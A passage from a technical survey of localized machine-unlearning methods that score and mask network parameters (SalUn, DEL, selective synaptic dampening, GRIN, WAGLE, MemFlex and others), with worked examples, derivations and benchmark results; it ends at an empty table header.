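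Sepahvand and colleagues also prove that the number of noisy fine-tuning steps sufficient to unlearn a single example grows only logarithmically with its privacy loss. In their experiments, privacy loss predicted which examples took longer to unlearn, even with ordinary fine-tuning, where the theory doesn't apply. Predictions were less reliable for groups of examples. Existing theoretical bounds were too loose to distinguish forget sets that needed different numbers of steps in practice, although ranking examples by their individual privacy losses helped.

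The limit also applies to each individual weight, because one weight can't reveal more about an example than all the weights together. It depends only on the total length of the gradient, so it is the same for every weight. It can therefore show that an example had little effect anywhere in the network, but not where a larger effect occurred.

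## Scores computed from the data to be forgotten

The simplest localized methods score parameters using only the trained weights and the forget set. Each parameter's score is the gradient of the forget set's loss, sometimes multiplied by another quantity. These methods don't use the retain set until the update begins. Scoring takes about as much computation as one epoch of training on the forget set.

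### SalUn

The best-known method of this kind is saliency unlearning, or SalUn. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, took the idea from saliency maps, which use gradients to show which pixels of a picture affect a network's output, and applied it to weights. The method has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient $g=\nabla L_f(\theta_o)$, where $\theta_o$ are the finished weights and $L_f$ is the average loss on the forget set with its correct labels.
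2. Set the mask entry $m_j$ to one if $|g_j|\ge\gamma$ and to zero otherwise. The usual threshold $\gamma$ is the median, which gives a budget of 50%.
3. Give each forget-set example a random wrong label $y'$ and find the change $\Delta\theta$ that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\ell(\theta_u;x,y')\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\ell(\theta_u;x,y)\right],\qquad \theta_u=\theta_o+m\odot\Delta\theta$$

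Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the retained data get. In the cat-and-dog network, 25 of the 50 parameters could change.

The first step is influenced most by examples that the network has learned badly. Suppose the network gives 19 of the 20 forget-set photographs a probability of 0.999 for the correct label, and the last one 0.6. At the network's output, the gradient has size 0.001 for each of the 19 and 0.4 for the last, so the last photograph contributes about 20 times as much as all the others together. Two photographs whose gradients for a weight are equal in size and opposite in sign add nothing to that weight's score, because SalUn takes the absolute value only after averaging.

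The score also does not depend on the retain set. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that unlearning may therefore damage the retained examples most similar to the forgotten ones.

Fan and colleagues first tested SalUn on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random 10% of the training data as the forget set. The table gives percentages. The attack score is the share of forget-set photographs that a membership inference attack classifies as unseen. The last column is the average distance from the retrained reference across the other four columns.

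| Method | Error on forget set | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 5.24 | 100.00 | 94.26 | 12.88 | 0 |
| Random labeling, no mask | 7.61 | 99.67 | 92.83 | 37.36 | 7.15 |
| Fine-tuning with a sparsity penalty | 4.19 | 97.74 | 91.59 | 9.84 | 2.26 |
| SalUn | 2.85 | 99.62 | 93.93 | 14.39 | 1.15 |

SalUn had the smallest average gap of the methods in the study and took under 3 minutes, compared with 43 for retraining. Almost all of its advantage over unmasked random labeling came from the attack score. On the forget set, the two methods were equally far from the reference, one with too many errors and the other with too few. When the forget set grew to half the training data, SalUn still had the smallest average gap, at 2.65, but its retain accuracy fell to 94.28%.

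SalUn also worked on diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture that fits a prompt. Instead of using wrong labels, it trains the model to respond to the unwanted prompt as it would to a different one. In 2023, Fan and colleagues used it to remove ten classes, one at a time, from the image generator Stable Diffusion. When the model was then prompted for the removed class, a separate classifier recognized that class in 0.2% of the pictures, compared with 0.6% for Erased Stable Diffusion and 57% for Forget-Me-Not, two earlier methods. SalUn also produced the fewest nude images in response to a standard set of inappropriate prompts. Retraining Stable Diffusion for comparison was too expensive, so these results show that the model stopped producing certain pictures, but not that it resembled a retrained one.

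Later studies used random masks to test whether SalUn's choice of weights matters.

### Weight times gradient

A common alternative multiplies each gradient by the weight itself:

$$s_j=|\theta_j\,g_j|$$

Multiplying a weight by its gradient gives a linear estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. The gradient alone describes the effect of changing each weight by the same small amount, which is a large relative change for a weight of 0.01 and a negligible one for a weight of 10.

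The two scores also respond differently to rescaling. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying such a unit's input by a positive number $c$ therefore multiplies its output by $c$. As a result, multiplying all of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and its bias by $c$, and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$, leaves the network's output unchanged for every input.

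The gradients do change. If an incoming weight is now $w'=cw$, a small change in $w'$ has only $1/c$ of the effect that the same change in $w$ used to have. For an outgoing weight $v'=v/c$, the effect is $c$ times as large. Hence

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w'}=\frac1c\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v'}=c\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}$$

and the factors cancel when each gradient is multiplied by its weight. Take a neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight, no offset, and $c=10$:

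| | Weight | Gradient | Weight × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming, before | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Outgoing, before | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Incoming, after | 5 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Outgoing, after | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

A gradient mask limited to one weight would select the incoming weight before the rescaling and the outgoing weight after it, even though the rescaling doesn't change the function the network computes.

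Rescaling is a more serious problem for the plain gradient if the goal is to measure parameter dependence. If the trained network and its retrained reference are both rescaled so that their incoming weights are ten times larger, the difference between those weights also becomes ten times larger. The gradient moves in the opposite direction, becoming ten times smaller. The weighted gradient stays the same, and so does the difference as a fraction of the weight.

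But a score can pass this test and still be wrong. The logistic weight of 6.91 used only for the hairless cat has a weighted gradient of only about 0.007, and the second parameter in the two-parameter example still scores zero. The weighted gradient also favors large weights, even when they have little to do with the forget set.

### DEL

Torkzadehmahani and colleagues use weighted gradients in Deletion by Example Localization, or DEL. They took the score, and the idea of selecting whole channels, from a slower procedure by Maini and colleagues that resets one channel at a time until the network gets an example wrong. DEL instead selects all its channels at once:

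1. For each parameter, add up weight times gradient over the batches of the forget set and take the absolute value, $s_j$.
2. Score each channel (or neuron, in networks without channels) by the average of its $h$ highest parameter scores.
3. Starting from the highest-scoring channel, select as many as the budget allows, and set the mask to one for all their parameters.
4. Give the selected parameters fresh starting values and train them on the retain set, together with the network's final classifier layer.

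Suppose $h=2$ and the budget for the cat-and-dog network is 20%, or ten parameters. If the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.1 in channel one and 0.6 and 0.6 in channel two, the averages are 0.5 and 0.6. DEL would then reset all ten parameters of channel two but not the highest-scoring parameter in the network, which is in channel one. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues defend selecting whole channels by arguing that any measure of importance is a rough guess, and that a guess about a whole channel is less likely to be wrong than one about a single weight.

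A December 2024 preprint by Torkzadehmahani and colleagues, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, tests the two choices separately with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The forget set was half of the bird images and half of the dog images, together 10% of the training data. Every version used a budget of 15%, reset the selected parameters and then fine-tuned. The table shows the retrained reference model's accuracy minus the unlearned model's, in percentage points. A negative forget gap means that the unlearned model forgot too little, and a positive one means that it lost more accuracy than it would have through retraining. The last two rows show results for scores that don't use the forget set.

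| Score | Forget gap, single parameters | Test gap, single parameters | Forget gap, channels | Test gap, channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (SalUn's choice for single parameters) | −7.58 | 3.63 | −12.33 | 1.55 |
| Weighted gradient (DEL's choice for channels) | 15.07 | 11.55 | 1.58 | 4.41 |
| Weighted gradient over the whole training set | 14.03 | 10.60 | −2.52 | 3.52 |
| Size of the weight alone | 15.50 | 10.80 | 6.02 | 5.64 |

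DEL's combination came closest to the reference on the forget set, although its test accuracy was slightly worse than with SalUn's choice. Neither part of the combination helped by itself. Weighted gradients on single parameters doubled the forget gap and lowered test accuracy by almost 12 points, while with plain gradients by channel the model retained even more of the forget set.

For single parameters, the last three rows are nearly the same. Selecting the largest weights, without using any data, had about the same effect as the weighted gradient on the forget set. This is probably because resetting large weights disrupts the whole network, which lowers accuracy on the forgotten birds and dogs along with everything else. For channels, the forget set made more of a difference, but scoring them on the whole training set still gave a forget gap of only 2.52 points and better test accuracy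 than DEL.

Torkzadehmahani and colleagues conclude that tailoring the mask to the forget set matters when the forget set differs from the rest of the data, and much less when it is a random sample. For a random 10% of CIFAR-10, the forget gap for channels was 0.65 with forget-set scores, 1.69 with training-set scores and 1.33 with weight size alone. These differences are so small that very little of DEL's success on this forget set can come from identifying the parameters that those particular images affected.

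They also compared DEL with resetting only the layers nearest the input (the shallowest) or nearest the output (the deepest), at many budgets. With small budgets, resetting the deepest layers preserved test accuracy but barely reduced accuracy on the forget set. Resetting the shallowest layers produced much more forgetting but lowered test accuracy. SalUn's mask produced a similar amount of forgetting to resetting the shallowest layers, with somewhat better test accuracy. DEL had the best trade-off between forgetting and test accuracy, and stayed close to the reference at several budgets.

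This doesn't mean that ResNet-18 stores what it learned about birds and dogs near the input, because the two baselines reset similar numbers of parameters but very different numbers of layers. The last of the network's four stages contains about three quarters of its parameters, so a 25% budget covers nearly everything before that stage when resetting starts from the input, but little more than the final convolutional layer when it starts from the output.

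In the main comparisons, each localized method used its best budget and unlearning objective. On the birds and dogs, DEL with a 30% budget had a forget gap of 0.43 and a test gap of 2.23, compared with −2.80 and 4.63 for SalUn. On the other two datasets, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet-100 (larger photographs in 100 classes), SalUn's mask also worked best with reset and fine-tuning, so the comparison isolates the effect of the mask.

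| Dataset and network | Method | Forget gap | Attack gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, vision transformer | DEL | 0.75 | −0.78 | 0.78 |
| | SalUn's mask | 1.71 | −1.71 | 2.55 |
| | Shallowest layers | 5.20 | −5.24 | 3.78 |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | DEL | 0.78 | −1.74 | 5.20 |
| | SalUn's mask | 1.36 | −2.19 | 6.09 |
| | Shallowest layers | −1.69 | 2.36 | 11.72 |

The SVHN rows use a forget set drawn from two classes, and the ImageNet-100 rows use a random one. DEL did best throughout, but on ImageNet-100 its lead over SalUn's mask is smaller than the margins of error, which are between 1 and 2 points. Fine-tuning all the parameters in the ordinary way kept test accuracy on ImageNet-100 within about half a point of the reference, but it forgot far too little. For a random forget set on SVHN, several methods that update every parameter had smaller attack gaps than DEL.

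### Selecting by curvature

*Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning* (Malekmohammadi, Lee and Xiong, 2025) selects parameters by the diagonal of the Hessian, which measures how sharply the loss curves when one parameter moves and the others stay fixed. The paper gives two opposite selection rules. According to the abstract and the description of the experiments, unlearning should update the parameters with the largest diagonal entries, but according to the method section and the conclusion, it should update those with the smallest. The results on handwritten digits also favor the smallest.

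The paper's argument supports updating the parameters with the smallest scores. An influence estimate that uses only the diagonal of the curvature matrix divides each parameter's gradient by its curvature, so parameters in flat directions tend to change most. Malekmohammadi and colleagues add that an attacker could more easily restore forgotten content through parameters that unlearning left in a flat region of the original loss.

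However, the rule ranks weights by curvature and ignores the gradient. A weight that doesn't affect the output for any photograph has zero curvature, so it would rank first even though it holds nothing to unlearn. The rule is also more sensitive to rescaling than SalUn's, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10 divides their gradients by 10 but their curvature by 100. The Hessian covers the whole training set, so the ranking is the same whichever examples someone wants to remove.

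Malekmohammadi and colleagues used the rule to choose a single layer, then updated that layer once to correct for wrong training labels. On a small four-layer network for handwritten digits, they tried every layer, and the one with the lowest average curvature gave the largest improvement in test accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 2,500 randomly changed labels, updating the selected layer of a ResNet-18 gave a test accuracy of 86.71%, compared with 85.21% for the last layer and 84.02% for fine-tuning the whole network. They measured the corrected network's accuracy on new pictures but did not compare it with a retrained reference network.

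### Soft masks

A mask doesn't have to consist of zeros and ones. Tran and Le (2025), in *WSS-CL*, multiply each parameter's update by

$$s_j=\left|\,2\sigma(g_j)-1\,\right|$$

where $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-t})$. The result is zero for a gradient of zero and approaches one for very large gradients. For small gradients it is about half the gradient's size, so a gradient of 0.01 gives 0.005 and the parameter moves only 0.5% as far as it otherwise would in that step. Besides favoring some parameters over others, a soft mask can therefore slow down the whole update.

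WSS-CL first trains the network to give every label the same probability on forget-set photographs. In the second stage, where the mask applies, it separates the network's internal representations of forgotten and retained photographs while continuing ordinary training on the retain set. Tran and Le tested the same procedure with no mask, a conventional gradient mask and the soft mask. The table shows the average gap to the retrained reference over the same four measures as for SalUn.

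| Dataset and size of forget set | No mask | Conventional mask | Soft mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 1.60 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 1.85 | 1.93 | 1.54 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 2.66 | 2.81 | 2.53 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 4.64 | 5.17 | 3.44 |

The soft mask did best each time, but the conventional mask did worse than no mask in three of the four cases. Tran and Le give no margins of error, and several of the differences are tiny. They report average gaps of 14.22 and 13.89 for SalUn on the two CIFAR-100 tasks, and WSS-CL's training objective works nearly as well without a mask, so almost all of WSS-CL's advantage over SalUn comes from that objective. Fan and colleagues had also tried a soft version of SalUn, which did worse than the hard one, with an average gap of 2.19 instead of 1.15.

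### Neurons in language models

Methods for language models often score neurons instead of weights. These neurons are usually in the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately, because earlier research found signs that these layers store facts. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a particular input.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, look for neurons that help a model reveal private information. They reduce one neuron's activation to zero, raise it back to its normal value $\beta$ in $m=20$ equal steps, and measure the gradient of the probability $P$ of the private text at each step:

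$$\mathrm{Att}=\frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a=j\beta/m}$$

Averaging the gradient along the path solves a problem that affects both SalUn and DEL, which is that the gradient is small where $P$ has flattened out. The sum approximates the total change in $P$ as a neuron's activation goes from zero to its normal value, so it can be large even when the final gradient is small. If the logistic weight of 6.91 were an activation, its score would be about 0.999 − 0.5, or roughly 0.5, whereas multiplying the value by the final gradient gives 0.007.

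DEPN then sets the highest-scoring neurons to zero, with no further training. For a batch of texts, it selects neurons by a vote based on each text's scores. Because the score estimates the effect of setting a neuron to zero, the method is well suited to reducing the probability of the text. The selected neurons are not necessarily the ones that training on the text changed. The score also covers one neuron at a time, and setting many to zero together can have a different effect from the sum of their individual effects.

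Wu and colleagues tested DEPN on BERT-base, a language model from 2018, after training it on emails from the company Enron. They measured how easily 20 phone numbers could be extracted from the model using *exposure*, which rises by one each time a number's rank among all possible numbers halves. Silencing 200 neurons, about 0.5% of those in the feed-forward layers, reduced the average exposure from 15.74 to 9.78, which corresponds to a rank about 60 times lower. Perplexity on other emails, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 3.07 to 3.11. But a model not trained on the emails had an exposure of 1.58, so most of the increase in exposure from training remained.

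Most of the neurons that DEPN selected were in the last three of the model's twelve layers, and this concentration increased over the first six rounds of training. This would be evidence of where the model stores the information only if the score were a reliable guide to storage.

*SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) adapts the score to models that generate text one token at a time. A neuron is called critical if its score exceeds a chosen fraction of the highest score in its layer. The printed formula uses the gradient of the loss without a minus sign, which would give the highest scores to neurons that make the unwanted answer *less* likely. This is presumably a notation error.

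SIMU then applies gradient difference with an optimizer that takes account of curvature. In the feed-forward layers, it updates only the critical neurons, but all the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, remain free to change. It is therefore only partly localized. On TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, the comparison with the same optimizer and no neuron mask was mixed:

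| Model | Mask | Exact matches, forget set | Exact matches, retain set | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 10.25% | 72.25% | 0.7957 |
| | Critical neurons | 20.00% | 78.00% | 0.7963 |
| OLMo-1B | None | 22.75% | 78.00% | 0.8235 |
| | Critical neurons | 10.25% | 75.50% | 0.8438 |

With the mask, the larger model kept more of the answers it was meant to retain but also more of the unwanted ones, as one would expect from almost any restriction on the update. The smaller model showed the opposite pattern. SIMU had a clearer advantage on LUME, a benchmark of invented stories, fake personal data and real documents, where it raised the larger model's overall score from 0.607 to 0.659.

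### Random-mask controls

Of these six methods, only DEL has a numerical comparison with random masks in its main results. Fan and colleagues show sample pictures from a small diffusion model trained to forget airplanes. With a random mask, some pictures turned into noise and some of the other classes lost quality, but the main paper gives no numbers for the difference. Neither Malekmohammadi and colleagues nor Tran and Le include random selection. The main results for DEPN and SIMU compare them with other training methods or an unmasked update, not with randomly chosen neurons.

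Torkzadehmahani and colleagues compared DEL's mask with a random mask that selected the same number of channels in each layer. With a 16% budget on the CIFAR-10 birds and dogs, accuracy on the forget set was 2.86 points above the reference with DEL's channels and 8.58 points above it with random ones. For SalUn, the gap was 8.26 points with its own mask and 13.26 with a random one. The selected masks therefore removed 5 to 6 points more of the excess accuracy, although they also lowered test accuracy slightly more. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues conclude that this proves "beyond doubt" that localized unlearning works by finding critical parameters.

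The control rules out the number of parameters and their distribution over layers as explanations, but not the size of the weights. Weighted gradients favor channels with large weights, and resetting those channels would probably reduce accuracy more than resetting random ones, whatever the network had stored in them. In the earlier test at a 15% budget, selecting channels by weight size alone lowered forget-set accuracy further than DEL did. DEL's random channels also came about as close to the reference as the weights SalUn selected (8.58 and 8.26 points), so working with whole channels and spreading them over the right layers may matter as much as the score.

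## Scores that compare forgotten with retained data

SalUn and DEL score parameters without using the retain set, so they may select ones that matter just as much for the retained data. In the cat-and-dog network, for example, they could pick a channel that responds to fur. Several other methods also compute a gradient on retained data and look for parameters that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set.

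### Four parameters

Take four parameters with these values:

| Parameter | Weight | Forget gradient | Retain gradient | Weight × forget gradient | Forget ÷ retain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 1 |
| b | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 15 |
| d | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |

If only one parameter can be updated, SalUn's score selects a, and DEL's weighted gradient selects b. For both parameters, the retain gradient is about as large as the forget gradient. The ratio selects c, where a small change affects the forget loss 15 times as much as the retain loss.

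The ratio also avoids two weaknesses of the plain gradient. Rescaling a ReLU neuron multiplies a weight's forget and retain gradients by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. The logistic weight that only the hairless cat's photograph uses has a forget gradient of only 0.001. But its gradient on the other photographs is zero, so it ranks above every parameter that the photographs share.

### Shrinking specialized parameters

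Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, compare squared gradients. For a set of examples $S$, they estimate the diagonal Fisher importance of parameter $i$ as

$$F_{S,i}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\left(\frac{\partial\log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

They compute it once for the forget set, $F_f$, and once for the whole training set, $F_D$. Because the squaring comes before the averaging, two photographs with opposite gradients don't cancel, as they do in SalUn. The method then shrinks some parameters toward zero:

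$$\theta_i\leftarrow\begin{cases}\beta_i\theta_i & \text{if } F_{f,i}>\alpha F_{D,i}\\ \theta_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \beta_i=\min\left(\frac{\lambda F_{D,i}}{F_{f,i}},\,1\right)$$

The constant $\alpha$ determines how specialized a parameter must be before it changes, and $\lambda$ determines how much of its value is kept. The cap of 1 prevents parameters from growing. The model is not trained further after this step.

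Suppose we use squared gradients as the Fisher values for the four parameters, and the retain gradient in place of the full-data gradient, with $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=1$. The forget-to-retain ratios of squared gradients are 1 for a, 0.69 for b, 0.09/0.0004 = 225 for c and 1 for d. Only c exceeds the threshold of 10. It is multiplied by 1/225, or about 0.0044, which reduces it from 0.5 to 0.0022.

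Foster and colleagues use the full training set instead of the retain set so that a developer can compute $F_D$ once, store it and discard the data. They argue that the two give nearly identical values when the forget set is small. But the values differ most for specialized parameters, which are the ones the method is meant to select. If the forget set makes up 1% of the data, the full-data value for c is 0.01×0.09 + 0.99×0.0004 ≈ 0.0013, and the ratio drops from 225 to 69. At 10% it drops to 9.6, which is below the threshold $\alpha=10$, so c is no longer selected. The ratio can't exceed the training set's size divided by the forget set's, so with this threshold the method can't change any parameters once the forget set reaches a tenth of the data.

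The method works well on the hairless cat's weight. If 999 other photographs don't use the weight, $F_D$ is a thousandth of $F_f$, so the method shrinks the weight from 6.91 to about 0.007, close to the zero that retraining would give.

Foster and colleagues chose to shrink parameters rather than set them to zero because a parameter just past the threshold should change less than one far past it. Their settings allow only a small difference, since every selected parameter has a ratio above $\alpha$ and is therefore multiplied by a factor below $\lambda/\alpha$. At the settings they used for ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets ($\alpha=10$, $\lambda=1$), each selected parameter loses more than 90% of its value. At those they used for a set of celebrity faces ($\alpha=50$, $\lambda=0.1$), it loses more than 99.8%.

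The table shows the results of three of their tests with ResNet-18, in percentages. CIFAR-20 groups the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broader ones, so "sea" is part of a larger class. The attack score here is the share of forget-set pictures that a membership inference attack identifies as training data.

| Forget set | Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
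| "Rocket" class, CIFAR-100 | Original | 80.90 | 76.27 | 93.40 |
| | Retrained reference | 0.00 | 72.83 | 1.04 |
| | Dampened | 0.00 | 74.54 | 2.20 |
| "Sea" subclass, CIFAR-20 | Original | 96.27 | 82.37 | 90.80 |
| | Retrained reference | 91.47 | 81.30 | 52.09 |
| | Dampened | 75.35 | 81.72 | 21.80 |
| 100 random pictures, CIFAR-10 | Original | 95.30 | 90.71 | 75.78 |
| | Retrained reference | 94.10 | 91.45 | 74.22 |
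| | Dampened | 93.61 | 88.68 | 72.65 |

The rocket result is the strongest, although "rocket" was one of the two classes on which Foster and colleagues tuned the constants. Dampening changed only 1.7% of the parameters and took 2 minutes, compared with 30 for retraining. On "sea", where the reference still classifies most of the pictures correctly, the method removed too much. With a vision transformer it removed too little, leaving an attack score of 82.20 compared with 65.96 for the reference.

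The random pictures barely test dampening. The original network was already within two points of the reference on every measure, so leaving it unchanged would have come about as close. None of the comparisons include dampening the same number of randomly chosen parameters.

### A ratio followed by noise

Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, apply the ratio to language models in a method called GRIN. The score is

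$$s_i=\frac{|g_{f,i}|}{|g_{r,i}|+\epsilon}$$

where $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the average loss on the forget and retain sets. The constant $\epsilon$ is the 5th percentile of the absolute retain gradients, and it keeps the score finite when a retain gradient is close to zero. With $\epsilon=0.02$, the smallest retain gradient in the example, the four scores are 0.98, 0.81, 7.5 and 0.83, so c still comes first by a wide margin.

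GRIN selects the highest-scoring weights, adds random noise to them, and then trains only those weights with an ordinary unlearning objective. Anjarlekar and Pombra reason that a trained model already fits both the forget set and the retain set, so its gradients are small and unlearning starts slowly. The noise moves the selected weights away from their trained values before unlearning begins.

The main test on TOFU was to make a LLaMA2-7B model forget 10% of the fictitious authors. The objective was preference optimization, which trains the model to answer questions about the forget set with refusals such as "I don't know". The test used budgets of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Keyword accuracy measures how many key facts from the correct answer appear in the model's reply, and keyword confidence measures the probability the model assigns to those facts.

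| Weights trained | Keyword accuracy, forget set | Keyword accuracy, retain set | Keyword confidence, forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.971 |
| All | 0.027 | 0.870 | 0.921 |
| Random selection | 0.027 | 0.866 | 0.965 |
| Largest forget gradients | 0.034 | 0.885 | 0.950 |
| Largest ratios | 0.016 | 0.933 | 0.956 |
| All, with noise | 0.017 | 0.885 | 0.900 |
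| Largest ratios, with noise (GRIN) | 0.015 | 0.933 | 0.948 |

The ratio preserved clearly more of the retained answers than random selection or the plain gradient, and noise made almost no difference to it. But the last column suggests that there was very little forgetting. GRIN's model had mostly learned to refuse. It almost never stated the facts it was meant to forget, yet its confidence in them fell only from 0.971 to 0.948. The main results don't include a retrained model for comparison.

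The pattern was different on WMDP-Cyber, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Anjarlekar and Pombra used a Zephyr-7B model with NPO and measured general knowledge with MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. Before unlearning, the model answered 45% of the cyber questions correctly, when guessing would give about 25%. Training all the weights reduced this to 28.2%, with 57.1% on MMLU. Training only the weights with the largest ratios gave nearly the same result (28.0% and 57.0%), and training those with the largest forget gradients gave 27.4% and 56.5%. The ratio did better than both alternatives only when noise was added, with 26.0% and 57.7%. Adding noise to all the weights gave 27.5% and 57.4%, so a large part of GRIN's advantage probably comes from the noise. The main results don't include margins of error or a test of noise on randomly chosen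 weights.

### Scaling a weight and minimizing again

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, derive their score from a bi-level problem, which is an optimization problem with another one inside it. They multiply each weight $\theta_i$ by a factor $\epsilon_i$, minimize the retain loss $\ell_r$ again, and ask how much the forget loss $\ell_f$ has changed:

$$\ell_f\bigl(\epsilon\odot\theta^*(\epsilon)\bigr)-\ell_f\bigl(\theta^*(1)\bigr),\qquad \theta^*(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\,\ell_r(\epsilon\odot\theta)$$

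The inner problem is there to protect performance on the retain set. The derivation has four steps:

1. Approximate the change in the forget loss by a straight line around $\epsilon=1$. The effect of scaling a weight is then the forget gradient times the change in the scaled weights.
2. Split that change into a direct part, equal to $\theta_i$, and an indirect part from minimizing the retain loss again.
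3. Find the indirect part in the same way as for influence functions, which gives an expression with an inverse Hessian.
4. Replace the Hessian with a single constant $\gamma$ on the diagonal. The indirect part becomes $-g_{r,i}/\gamma$.

The result is

$$S_i=\left(\theta_i-\frac{g_{r,i}}{\gamma}\right)g_{f,i}$$

and the mask selects the weights for which $S_i$ is largest in absolute size.

The derivation has a gap. The retain loss depends only on the products $\epsilon_i\theta_i$, so if the factor $\epsilon_i$ doubles a weight, minimizing the retain loss again can halve $\theta_i$. If the network returns to the same minimum, the exact effect on the forget loss is zero for every weight and every nonzero factor. The score is nonzero only because the approximation drops a curvature term that would cancel $\theta_i$. A factor of zero would remove the weight, which retraining couldn't undo, but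 the derivation covers only small changes.

The score's behavior depends almost entirely on $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is very large, the second part vanishes and $S_i$ becomes the weighted gradient, which picks b in the example. When $\gamma$ is one millionth, the second part outweighs the first wherever the retain gradient is more than a millionth of the weight. The ranking then follows the product of the two gradients, which is 0.81 for a, 0.30 for b, 0.01 for d and 0.006 for c. WAGLE would leave out c even if it could select three of the four weights. A product favors weights with large gradients on both sets, so with a small $\gamma$ the score does roughly the opposite of GRIN's score.

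Jia and colleagues set $\gamma$ to $10^{-6}$ on TOFU and WMDP, $10^4$ for removing text from the Harry Potter books, and $10^6$ for reducing toxic replies. They interpret $\gamma$ as an estimate of the retain loss's curvature, which they expect to be small when the retain set resembles the training data. For the Harry Potter and toxicity tasks, they took the retain set from C4, a general collection of web text that matched the training data poorly. Larger values of $\gamma$ worked better on these tasks, and at those values WAGLE made almost no use of the retain gradient.

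The best budgets were between 80% and 95% of the weights, so the mask was mostly used to choose the small share to freeze. The table gives averages for LLaMA2-7B on TOFU and Zephyr-7B on WMDP, here with both biology and cyber questions. On TOFU, forgetting and utility are each averages of several measures. On WMDP, forgetting is the error rate on the dangerous questions, and utility is accuracy on MMLU.

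| Benchmark and objective | Mask | Forgetting | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, gradient difference | None | 0.516 | 0.812 |
| | Random | 0.495 | 0.809 |
| | WAGLE | 0.535 | 0.813 |
| TOFU, NPO | None | 0.958 | 0.562 |
| | Random | 0.955 | 0.423 |
| | WAGLE | 0.960 | 0.619 |
| TOFU, preference optimization | None | 0.723 | 0.889 |
| | Random | 0.719 | 0.877 |
| | WAGLE | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| WMDP, gradient difference | None | 0.656 | 0.446 |
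| | WAGLE | 0.687 | 0.553 |
| WMDP, NPO | None | 0.687 | 0.375 |
| | WAGLE | 0.703 | 0.503 |

WAGLE did best in every group, though on TOFU the differences were small except for utility under NPO. Utility gains were much larger on WMDP, but that comparison didn't include a random mask. On WMDP, NPO without a mask also gave the retain loss four times as much weight as the masked version did, so the mask wasn't the only difference. On both benchmarks, a model scores better on forgetting the further it moves from the forgotten answers, regardless of whether it matches a retrained reference.

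Anjarlekar and Pombra also tested WAGLE on TOFU with preference optimization. WAGLE preserved more keywords from the retained data than training all the weights did (0.913 compared with 0.870), but fewer than the ratio did (0.933). It removed slightly fewer keywords from the forgotten data than either.

### Comparing the directions of two gradients

A ratio of absolute gradients ignores whether the two gradients point the same way. Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *To Forget or Not?*, use direction to select whole modules, such as one weight matrix in one layer. Their method, MemFlex, replaces each forget-set answer with a random one, computes the gradient, repeats this five times and averages the results. It does the same for the retained data. A module may change if it meets two conditions:

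$$\cos(G_f,G_r)=\frac{\langle G_f,G_r\rangle}{\lVert G_f\rVert\,\lVert G_r\rVert}<\mu\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{average of }|G_f|>\sigma$$

Here $G_f$ and $G_r$ are the module's averaged forget and retain gradients, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are thresholds. A low cosine means that an update for the forget set points in a different direction from one for the retain set. The second condition excludes modules that hardly affect the forget set. (The printed formula for the average uses the retain gradient, presumably by mistake.)

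Suppose a and b form one module, and c and d another. The first module has a cosine of 0.997 and the second 0.50. With a threshold of 0.9 and $\sigma$ below 0.2, MemFlex would leave the first module unchanged and update the second, including d, which matters equally to both sets.

In SalUn, poorly learned examples can dominate the score. The random answers prevent this because nearly all of them have a low probability and therefore a large gradient, so every example counts about equally. But these gradients measure how the network would learn a wrong answer, which may not involve the parameters that store the right one.

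Tian and colleagues tested MemFlex on KnowUnDo, a benchmark they designed so that forgotten and retained facts concern the same person or book. In the privacy part, the model has to forget a fictitious author's parents, email and home address but remember the author's genre and awards. In the copyright part, it should stop rewriting or continuing a book but still be able to review it. The table shows the percentage of the time that models failed to give the forgotten answers, and the percentage of the time that they gave the retained ones.

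| Model and data | Method | Forgotten | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
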